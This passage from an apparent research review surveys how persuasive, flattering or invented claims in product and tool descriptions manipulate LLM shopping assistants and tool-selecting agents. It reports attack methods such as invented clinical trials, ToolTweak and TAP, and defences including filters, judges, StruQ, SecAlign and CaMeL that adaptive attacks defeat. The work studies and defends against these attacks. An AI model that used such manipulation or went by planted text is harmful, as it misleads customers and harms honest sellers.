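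Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand one advantage at a time. It won 6.0% of trials when ratings were equal and 64.3% when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. Linear interpolation between these two results gives a 50% win rate at 0.075 stars, though nobody tested that value. By the same method, the invented brand would also have won half the trials with a price cut of 7.3% or 1.6 times as many reviews.

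They conclude that the brand name affects the model's choice only when nothing else distinguishes the products. Full rankings of ten products support this. Products with the best specifications ranked first on average whether the brand was real or invented, and those with the worst ranked near the bottom. With middling specifications, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented ones 5.6.

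This reading fits GPT and Gemini better than Claude. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. No rating advantage raised its share with Claude above 42.5%, so the 0.075-star threshold doesn't apply to that model. But Claude did respond to stronger evidence. When the invented brand had better specifications in every respect, the three models together chose the real brand in only 21 of about 690 trials. Even if all 21 were Claude's, it still chose the invented brand about nine times in ten.

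A famous name works more like a head start than a tiebreaker, because each model needs a certain amount of evidence to choose against it. For GPT and Gemini, a rating advantage of a tenth of a star is usually enough. Claude either favors the famous name more strongly to begin with or gives ratings less weight, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

It also can't fully separate a liking for famous names from caution about unknown ones. When asked in Chinese for their five favourite sunscreens, the models named the real brand, EltaMD, at most 20% of the time, yet they always chose it over the invented names. Chu and Hou argue that real distrust of unknown brands would take a large advantage to overcome, but mild distrust would look the same as a mild liking for the famous brand. A test with two real brands, one much better known than the other, would help settle this.

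### Invented evidence

In the next experiment, the two products had identical specifications, and Chu and Hou added persuasive text to the invented brand's description only. One version appealed to authority by mentioning dermatologists and a successful peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. No such trial existed. With this text, the invented brand won 73.3% of trials, compared with about 4% without it. The table shows how often it won with each kind of advantage:

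| Advantage of the invented brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 22% | 92% | 83% |
| Authority, mild | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Authority, moderate (the invented trial) | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Authority, strong | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Social proof (popularity and satisfied users) | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Anchoring (comparison with dearer products) | 0% | 34% | 3% |
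| Scarcity (small batches that sell out) | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Loss aversion (the harm of going without) | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Chu and Hou estimate that the invented trial had the same effect as a 0.17-star rating advantage. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because the effect of ratings levelled off. The 95% confidence interval for the invented trial's win rate runs from 59% to 87%. The lower end corresponds to an advantage of about 0.09 stars, but the upper end is outside the range they tested, where no rating advantage won more than 77% of trials. With Claude, the invented trial did better than every rating advantage.

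The strong version of the authority claim named a university laboratory, a journal and an award. It worked on GPT and Gemini even more often but almost stopped working on Claude. Combining the moderate authority claim with social proof also lowered its success rate with Claude, from 55.0% to 21.2%. Chu and Hou suggest that Claude may have treated these descriptions as too good to be true. But the strong version also named institutions that a model might have information about, so the results don't show that exaggeration alone caused the drop.

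### When every rival makes the same claim

If invented evidence works so well, other brands will copy it. Chu and Hou went back to lists of ten products and gave the moderate authority claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands, while keeping the real brand's description neutral.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the model scored each product separately, as in the softmax formula. A single brand with the claim beat the real brand by odds of 4.05 to 1. If each of $k$ such brands kept the same odds, the real brand's share would be $1/(1+4.05k)$.

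| Invented brands with the claim | Real brand's share, observed | Real brand's share, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 2.7% |

Chu and Hou explain the recovery by saying that when everyone makes the same claim, it no longer distinguishes them, so the model falls back on the famous name. This fits the idea of a prior that decides ties, but the last row isn't a tie, because the real brand was the only one of the ten without clinical evidence.

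The claim probably became less believable because nine unknown brands all reported a trial with 120 participants and the same result, which looks like copied text. A careful shopper might also distrust all nine and buy the familiar product. If this explains the recovery, it may not happen in a real market, where each brand would cite a different trial. Giving every invented brand its own wording and numbers would test this.

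The recovery also differed between models. With three claims, the real brand won 71.9% of trials with both Claude and Gemini but only 21.9% with GPT. With all nine claims, it won 99.4% with Claude, 96.2% with GPT and 84.9% with Gemini.

In Chu and Hou's results, the invented brands won nothing when none of them made the claim and about 0.7% each when all of them did, so they ended up slightly better off, apart from the effort of writing the text. This doesn't quite match Chu and Hou's comparison of the competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains by acting but all end up worse off than if nobody had acted. They also emphasise that brands without the claim won none of the 1,414 trials in which a rival had it, but those brands had also won nothing when no brand made the claim.

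### Papers, products and job applicants

Filandrianos and colleagues edited descriptions of coffee machines, cameras and books in *Bias Beware* (2025). According to Chu and Hou's account of the study, authority and social proof both affected recommendations, and authority had a larger effect than scarcity or price promotions. Wang notes in *Advertising to Agents* (2026) that such edits could also lower a product's chances of being recommended.

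Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, extended the question to choices with a correct answer. In each test, a model had to pick the best of about five options:

- **Papers:** one that reviewers had rated above 7, among others rated between 5 and 6.
- **Products:** one that met all of a shopper's requirements, among others that missed one.
- **Job applicants:** one who met all three criteria for a job, among others who met two.

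The researchers then added a claim to one of the weaker options. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Option and added claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: famous institution | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Paper: popularity online | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Paper: sweeping claims of novelty | 0.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
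| Product: prestigious brand | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Product: high sales | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Product: flash sale or low stock | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Applicant: recommended by an authority | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Applicant: competing job offer | +6.5 | +7.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |

(For Gemini 3 Pro and high sales, the paper prints a drop of 24.5 points, but its own before and after figures differ by 28.5.)

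Small changes in this table are weak evidence of a real effect. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on job applicants before any claim was added ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% between experiments, although the task should have been the same each time. The gains from a competing job offer are much smaller than that variation.

The larger effects agree with the skincare results. Authority worked on every model in every task. Social proof worked on every model in Tang and colleagues' tests and on two of the three in the skincare experiment. Claims of scarcity mostly failed, except on two older GPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

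The studies disagree on whether authority or popularity works better for products, but they tested different kinds of authority. In the skincare test, authority meant a clinical trial, which is direct evidence about the product, while Tang and colleagues used the name of an invented luxury brand. "Use authority" is therefore too vague to be a reliable rule for sellers or a good basis for a filter.

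The paper-review result is the most worrying. An author's institution may be some evidence of a paper's quality, but the model had the paper itself to judge. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason.

Tang and colleagues also widened the gap between job applicants, so that the weaker ones missed two of the three criteria. An authority's recommendation for a weaker applicant had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%, but with the wider gap, accuracy stayed at about 99%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had become more resistant, because the same effect would be hard to see at such high accuracy. The original drop was 0.7 in log-odds, and an equal drop from 98.5% would lower accuracy only to 97.0%, or three more errors in 200 questions. Like the effect of synonyms in a user's question, the effect of a recommendation is easiest to see when the options are closely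 matched.

It helped to warn the model in the system prompt to guard against bias and judge quality. With the warning, claims of high sales lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.5 points instead of 19.5, and references to famous institutions lowered it by 3.5 instead of 10.0.

### Choosing between tools

Agents often find their tools in registries, public directories where providers name and describe their own tools. An agent usually has no record of how well a tool has worked, so it depends on this text even more than a shopping assistant depends on product descriptions.

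Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They tested both orders, because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table shows how many times the models used the edited tool for each use of the original:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
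|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Asks the model to call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of these | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Mentions a well-known company or person | 1.1–1.4 | about 1.0 |
| Combines several edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Describing a tool as the most effective one, which involves no instruction, worked better than asking the model to call it. But the combined edit also includes that request, so the ratios of more than ten to one don't come from persuasion alone.

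These results also don't hold for models in general. Across ten models, the combined edit beat the original by an average of 56.3% to 18.3%, while the shorter edit in the third row won by 81.8% to 7.3%. With OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the shorter edit won by 87.2% to 0.0% and the combined one by 45.4% to 37.8%. Adding more claims can therefore backfire with tools too, as it did with Claude and skincare.

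### Automating the search for a better description

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to revise a tool's name and description over ten rounds, based on how often an agent picked the tool over four competitors. They assume the attacker is an ordinary provider who can read competitors' listings and gets usage figures and sample requests from the platform.

They compared this method with a fixed set of promotional sentences adapted from Faghih and colleagues. They also tested a defence in which the agent's own model rewrites every description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows how often agents picked the promoted tool:

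| Agent's model | Original description | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, after rewriting | ToolTweak adapted to the rewriting | Fixed sentences | Fixed sentences, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
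| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

The often-quoted rise from 20% to 81% applies only to DeepSeek. On the other five models, the fixed sentences worked better than the automated search. But ToolTweak survives rewriting better, perhaps because it also changes the tool's name, which the defence does not change.

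The other defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. The filter failed, although Sneh and colleagues write in their summary that both defences reduced bias. ToolTweak's descriptions were on average slightly more predictable than the human-written ones, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so a strict filter would have rejected ordinary text. Because the promotional descriptions were usually much longer, they suggest combining length with perplexity, but they did not test such a filter.

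### Preferences without an attacker

Even if nobody tries to influence them, agents don't divide their requests evenly between equivalent tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five tools that could all do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They sent 100 requests to each group, with the tools in five different orders, and measured how far the choices were from an even split:

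$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac1K\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of requests that went to tool $i$, and $K$ is the number of tools. If one tool gets 60% of the requests and the other four get 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4, so 40% of the requests would have to move to make the split even. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for particular tools and between 0.17 and 0.50 for list positions.

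Blankenstein and colleagues studied 50 existing tools and found that the best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the requests. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, unlike in the experiments with edited descriptions, perhaps because few of the existing descriptions contained such bold claims. Together, all the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity.

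In another experiment, they continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one tool. The tool's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This is direct evidence that more frequent mentions in training text can create a preference, as the Alder's reviews did in the laptop example. But the effect was limited, since the tool still received less than the 20% it would have had under an even split.

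They also tested a remedy in which a small model lists every tool that can do the job and the software picks one at random. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. Once a tool is on the list, neither better wording nor better quality improves its chance of being picked, though a provider might get extra chances by registering the same tool several times.

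### Praise with no information in it

Most of these experiments used claims that would be relevant if true. Wang instead tested praise with no checkable content, such as calling a weather tool "world-class" or popular with developers. A program confirmed that the phrases contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do.

Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of selections from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4 mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, added less than praise did, at 28 points with nano and 40 with mini. These results are provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise phrases make no factual claims. List position had a larger effect. Both models chose the first of two identical tools about 72 points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured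 the second in an earlier experiment.

Praise never persuaded either GPT model to choose a tool that didn't cover the right country or language. Numerical limits were different. When a request needed a 300 MB file, for example, and the praised tool could handle only 5 MB, nano still chose it 80% of the time. It did so 50% of the time without praise, so part of the problem was comparing the numbers. Over four such applications, nano chose the tool that could do the job in these shares of trials:

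| Format of the listing | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields for each limit | 88% | 75% |

Separate fields therefore helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise. With mini, they made no clear difference unless the registry also removed the sales text.

In the earlier experiment, a "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only Claude. A different warning did help GPT-4o in Tang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it was more specific about what the model should do.

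### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Chu and Hou distinguish three kinds of authority claim: real evidence, vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and invented evidence. They recommend the first two to marketers and say the third may be false advertising. But their successful experiments used invented evidence, which they elsewhere describe as legitimate marketing copy. The mild version, which only mentioned input from dermatologists, won just 12% to 15% of trials. A true report of a clinical trial would presumably work as well as the false one, since the model can't tell them apart.

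Some changes to a description are clearly legitimate or clearly deceptive. If the Birch's manufacturer adds the laptop's true battery life, it gives customers a good reason to buy the laptop. Adding usage examples to a tool's description is also legitimate. Good practice recommends it, and it also increased tool use in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Inventing a battery test is deceptive, whether the reader is a person or a model.

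Empty praise is harder to judge. Sellers have long called their products world-class, and a rule against persuasive wording would ban most copywriting. If competing products are equally good, the customer loses nothing when praise sways the model, though the competitors lose sales.

On the other hand, a customer who asks an assistant may see only a recommendation that appears to come from a neutral adviser, and can't discount praise they never see. A manufacturer that adds praise because it knows the model won't discount it is relying on the customer not seeing it. When the praised product can't do what the customer needs, as with the 5 MB tool, this meets the definition of manipulation, because the wording serves the seller at the customer's expense.

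A reasonable test is whether customers would still accept the recommendation if they knew which words had produced it. Most would accept one produced by "16-hour battery life" but not one produced by "world-class". The test is hard to apply to a single recommendation because a model's explanation of its choice may be wrong. Applying it requires controlled comparisons like Wang's, which a shop or registry could run but a customer can't.

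### When the platform profits too

Sellers write the descriptions, but the platform decides the order in which the model receives them. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which both can exploit an AI shopping agent. No language model took part. The simulated agent gives each product a score based on its quality $q$, its price $p$ and a bonus $B$ for biases:

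$$U=0.15q-0.30p+B$$

It then chooses between six products with the softmax formula. First place in the list adds 1.30 to a product's score, a badge such as "Top Pick" adds 1.20, and a persuasive description adds up to 1.50 and has more effect near the top of the list. Affonso based these values on earlier studies of language models and people.

The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which actions earned them the most, without communicating. The simulation measured consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price, against a market with honest descriptions and ranking by quality:

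| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The combined loss was more than twice the 17.4% expected if the two effects were independent, because a platform that ranks products by sellers' payments lets poor products buy the positions where persuasive text works best. When the platform ranks by quality, those positions go to good products, so persuasion helps the customer. Affonso calls the harmful combination vertical tacit collusion, and argues that competition law would be hard to apply to it because the platform and the sellers never make an agreement.

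The simulation shows how ranking and descriptions can interact, but the size of the loss depends heavily on its assumptions. Before biases, the scores of the best and worst products differ by only 0.05, so an agent with these weights and no biases would choose almost at random. The paper's formulas would then give a consumer surplus of about 0.14, lower than the 0.19 that remains when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. The fair market reaches 0.30 only because the agent's biases lead it to choose from the top of an honestly ranked list. A real model that gave more weight to quality would depend less on the platform ranking products honestly.

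The simulation also suggests that ranking causes most of the harm. Position bias alone caused a loss of 29.4%, while bias towards persuasive descriptions alone produced a gain of 10.3%. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' learning benefited consumers even when payments determined two-thirds of the ranking, but harmed them when payments determined all of it. Under these assumptions, the electronics shop could let manufacturers write flattering descriptions without much harm to its customers, as long as it didn't also let them pay for their position in the list.

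## Detecting manipulation and limiting its effects

The electronics shop can check for manipulative descriptions before they reach its assistant, and it can limit the effect any description has. The difficulty depends partly on what the manufacturers know about the assistant.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a text would raise a product's rank, while an attacker with black-box access can only submit text and look at the result. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when the attacker didn't know the deployed prompt, white-box access produced the weakest attacks, despite giving the attacker more information.

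They compared 15 ways of editing a description:

- Three methods used the ranking model's weights to compute a string of text to add.
- Ten had a language model rewrite the description in a set style, for instance with added quotations, without any access to the ranking model.
- One had a language model write a persuasive addition in a single attempt.
- One, called TAP, had a language model write several additions, submit them to the ranking system and revise whichever ranked best.

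The benchmark has 83 lists of 7 to 10 items, mostly products. Each item took a turn as the one to promote, which gave 729 targets. Llama 3.1 8B ranked every list in ten random orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank before the edit ($r_b$) and after it ($r_a$). In a list of $L$ items, the gain is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_b-r_a}{L-1}$$

A gain of 1 means that the target moved from last place to first. The table converts the average gains into places in a list of ten:

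| Method | Access | Average gain | Places in a list of ten | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Queries to the deployed system | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining all styles | None | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Rewrite with quotations | None | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Single persuasive addition | None | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
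| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
| STS (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% |

TAP gained more than three times as much as the single attempt, although the same model wrote the text for both. The larger gain came from the deployed system's feedback, which took only 74 rankings per target on average. But a seller can also do well without feedback. TAP's lead over the best rewriting style was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the two were about equal when GPT-4o mini did the ranking.

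Each white-box method optimised its text under its own prompt, but Nimase and colleagues then ranked the products with a different one. TAP, however, received feedback from the ranking prompt. The white-box methods' low scores therefore don't show that access to a model's weights is useless to an attacker. A white-box attacker who also knew the shop's prompt template might do much better, but the benchmark did not include one.

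Keeping the template secret may therefore help against attacks computed from the weights, but not much against a manufacturer who can query the assistant. The manufacturer could also do most of the searching on another model. Additions that TAP found with Llama gained 0.160 on a Qwen model and 0.187 on a Mistral model, though only 0.096 on GPT-4o mini. These tests kept the same prompt, so the additions might transfer less well to a shop with an unknown template.

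Gains from different studies are hard to compare. One set of StealthRank texts gained 0.25 on average with StealthRank's own evaluation software and 0.05 with the benchmark's. The two programs differed in prompt wording, prompt layout and how they handled list order, and the researchers did not separate the effects of these differences.

### Three filters and what gets past them

Nimase and colleagues also tested how easily a platform could detect the edits. A keyword filter flags any description that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases common in promotion, such as "best" or "top choice". A perplexity filter flags unpredictable text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

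$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 10%, the perplexity would be 10. The third filter is an LLM judge, which estimates whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

Filters also flag some honest text. The keyword filter flagged 6% of the original descriptions, so the researchers set the judge's threshold to flag the same share. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text and measured the remaining gain. The two filters together flagged 10% of the originals.

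| Method | Gain before filtering | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after keywords | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, additions by Llama | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, additions by Qwen | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
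| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

The researchers measured only how much each method changed perplexity. The white-box methods raised it by a factor of 1.6 to 9, so a filter would catch many of their garbled strings. But TAP and the effective rewriting styles made descriptions more predictable than the originals, on average, so a perplexity filter would miss them, as it missed ToolTweak's tool descriptions.

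The judge looks much better by another measure, scoring a TAP addition by Llama higher than an original description 95% of the time. But that figure summarises performance at every possible threshold, including some that would flag a large share of honest sellers. At the threshold that flags 6% of originals, the judge missed 40% of these additions.

Edits that passed were often effective. The judge flagged 31% of the rewrites that combined all styles, but removing them lowered the average gain by only 14%, because most of them had not promoted their product. The keyword filter caught 74% of the same rewrites but only 19% of the rewrites with added statistics, so the two filters complement each other.

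A threshold also has to fit the catalogue. The researchers set one to flag 5% of originals in four of the datasets, but it flagged 43% in the fifth, which had 30 products. The results are probably optimistic, because no attacker in the benchmark tried to avoid detection by the judge.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose sellers have manipulated 50 of a shop's 1,000 listings. The shop's filter catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 6% of the rest, the same rates as the judge's for TAP additions by Llama.

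| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 87 flags (34%) are correct. The filter is ten times as likely to flag a manipulative prompt as a benign one (60% against 6%), but benign prompts outnumber manipulative ones 19 to 1, so the odds that a flagged prompt is manipulative are 10 to 19.

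If the shop automatically moved flagged products to the bottom of the list, it would penalize 57 honest sellers along with 30 dishonest ones. The filter could still help reviewers choose which listings to read first. Someone who read the 87 flagged listings would find 30 manipulated ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about four.

### Judging how a description persuades

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got far fewer false alarms in *SCI-Defense* by asking a judge more specific questions. The judge scores each description from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided argument that ends in a verdict. Its instructions include ordinary and manipulative examples of each. For instance, a plain star rating should score low on social proof, while "everyone is switching" should score high.

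The system combines the scores $s_j$, using fixed weights $w_j$ and the highest single score $m$:

$$S=\max\left(\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_js_j,\;b\right),\qquad b=\begin{cases}0.5+0.6(m-0.65)&\text{if }m\ge0.65\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system flags a description if $S$ reaches 0.55. A highest score of 0.7 makes $b$ 0.53, which is below the threshold, but a highest score of 0.8 makes it 0.59, so in practice one device used forcefully is enough. The system also runs two simpler checks, one for unpredictable text and one for listings stuffed with search terms. It moves flagged products to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that the seller can appeal.

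Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 texts that argued at length for a product or web page. A program had rewritten each text up to five times, using feedback from the ranking model. The system caught 89.6% of the texts written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and it flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three.

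At these rates, the shop with 50 manipulated listings would get about 58 flags, and 80% of them would be right. If sellers had manipulated only 5 of the 1,000 listings, 28% of the flags would be right.

But the attacks were easy to recognise because they were long. A simple length limit caught 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews, with about as many false alarms. When the researchers cut the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, 17.5% to 19% of the target products still reached the top three, and SCI-Defense lowered this only to between 15% and 19%. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, so it might have recognised its own style, although GPT-4o made the same decision on 98.9% of a sample.

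The judge missed other kinds of text because they don't contain arguments. The system flagged 2% of rewrites in an authoritative tone, 3% of those with added statistics, and 1% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product. The judge in GEO-Bench, which was given a broader question, caught 74% of rewrites with added statistics but raised more false alarms. A shop might therefore catch more manipulation by asking a judge both kinds of question.

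Neither judge checks whether a claim is true. SCI-Defense is designed to treat a single certification as ordinary, so a modestly worded report of an invented battery test would probably pass. The system already runs at TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations.

### The cost of rewriting every listing

A platform can neutralise every description without trying to detect manipulation. Yu and colleagues compared SCI-Defense with two ways of doing this on 240 of their attacks, 105 of which had lifted the target into the top three. The first had a language model paraphrase each description neutrally, and the second cut each description to 500 characters.

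| | Paraphrase all | Cut all to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings changed or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 43 of 1,078 | 48 of 1,078 | 6 of 1,078 |

The last row understates the harm to honest sellers, because most of the 1,078 listings were never in the top three. The 120 searches had only 360 top-three places, so at least 12% of the honest listings in those places lost them after paraphrasing, and at least 13% after cutting.

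Paraphrasing all the text works better than SCI-Defense against manipulation that SCI-Defense can't recognise. In a separate test, 51 products had reached the top three after their text was rewritten to add such things as statistics or a confident tone. Paraphrasing blocked 35 of them, while cutting blocked 30 and SCI-Defense blocked only 10. However, paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of the 44 products that had reached the top three through clearer or more fluent wording, while SCI-Defense pushed out none.

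Whether that is harmful depends on the shop's aims. A seller who explains a laptop clearly has helped customers, but clear writing doesn't make the laptop better. If the shop wants recommendations to depend only on the products, a neutral paraphrase is a reasonable choice, and the shop can store the paraphrase instead of paying for a new one with every search. Cutting text is riskier because it may remove product details such as battery life.

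### Separating instructions from data

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI's rules require. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources, generating new attacks during training. The model's average score on 16 tests of its ability to rank instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

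*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used only two levels, the developer's prompt and the data. Its software separates the two with reserved markers and deletes any such markers from the data, so an attacker can't imitate them exactly. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the data contained extra instructions and the correct response ignored them. Attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Llama, one automated attack's success rate fell from 97% to 9%, but another's fell only from 97% to 58%.

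StruQ trains the model only on the correct response. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains it to prefer the correct response over one that obeys the injected instruction. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

These results did not hold up against attackers who adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and attempts to defeat safety training. Programs and people revised the attacks after seeing how each defence responded. For most of the defences, the original reports gave attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Meta SecAlign, a larger model built with an improved version of SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

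Detectors did little better, with adaptive attacks getting past three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The attackers all had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could also see the detector's confidence score. A laptop manufacturer would rarely have either. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but the defences may still stop casual attempts, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge for detectors.

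Newer evidence doesn't settle whether better training has solved this. IH-Challenge trained its model against changing attacks, but the agent test where the model reached the top score used a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents was still limited in scope.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

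A system called CaMeL is designed to stay safe even if a model falls for an injected instruction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program of the actions to take.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs.
3. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

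On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. Rewording an attack should help less against CaMeL than against a detector, because CaMeL's rules apply however convincing the text is.

In the shop, the plan might be to search the catalogue, have the second model pick a laptop, and show its answer to the customer. A product description then couldn't make the assistant place an order or send out the customer's address. But the second model still reads the descriptions, so one of them could still sway it to answer "the Birch", which is a permitted answer. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls this content-only manipulation, because the agent takes the same actions and only their content changes.

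### Why a persuasive description gets through

The difference between these defences shows up in what each could do about three kinds of text in the Birch's description:

| Text in the description | Training to ignore instructions in data | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An order to send out the customer's address | The model should ignore it | The software blocks the action |
| An order to recommend the Birch | The model should ignore it | No forbidden action to block |
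| An invented battery test | No order to ignore | No forbidden action to block |

These defences aren't designed for the case in the last row. StruQ counts an attack as successful only if the model follows a hidden instruction, so misleading a model with a false battery test wouldn't count. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that separating instructions from data is ineffective against persuasive rewriting.

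*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compared pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause. In some, that clause falsely claimed the user's authorisation, without any of the usual phrases for overriding instructions. The detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested two prompt-based defences. Spotlighting marks where outside text begins and ends, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. When the planted text misrepresented what the agent was observing, Spotlighting raised the rate at which GLM-5 went along with it from 7.1% to 18.6%. Sandwiching helped more consistently, lowering the overall rate across all kinds of planted text from 12.9% to 9.3% for GLM-5 and from 12.0% to 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also made both models less likely to point out the manipulation.

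Warning the model has had mixed results too. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) found that warnings in the user's message did not work against invented evidence, while warnings in the system prompt helped a little but failed against well-disguised statements. Tang and colleagues' warning to GPT-4o about product claims worked better, so the benefit probably depends on the model and on how obvious the manipulation is.

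### Checks based on known tendencies

A shop that knows its model's priors can use that knowledge to test an answer. Some of these checks have experimental support, but mostly from other tasks:

| Check | Where researchers have tested it | Evidence on manipulated product text |
|---|---|---|
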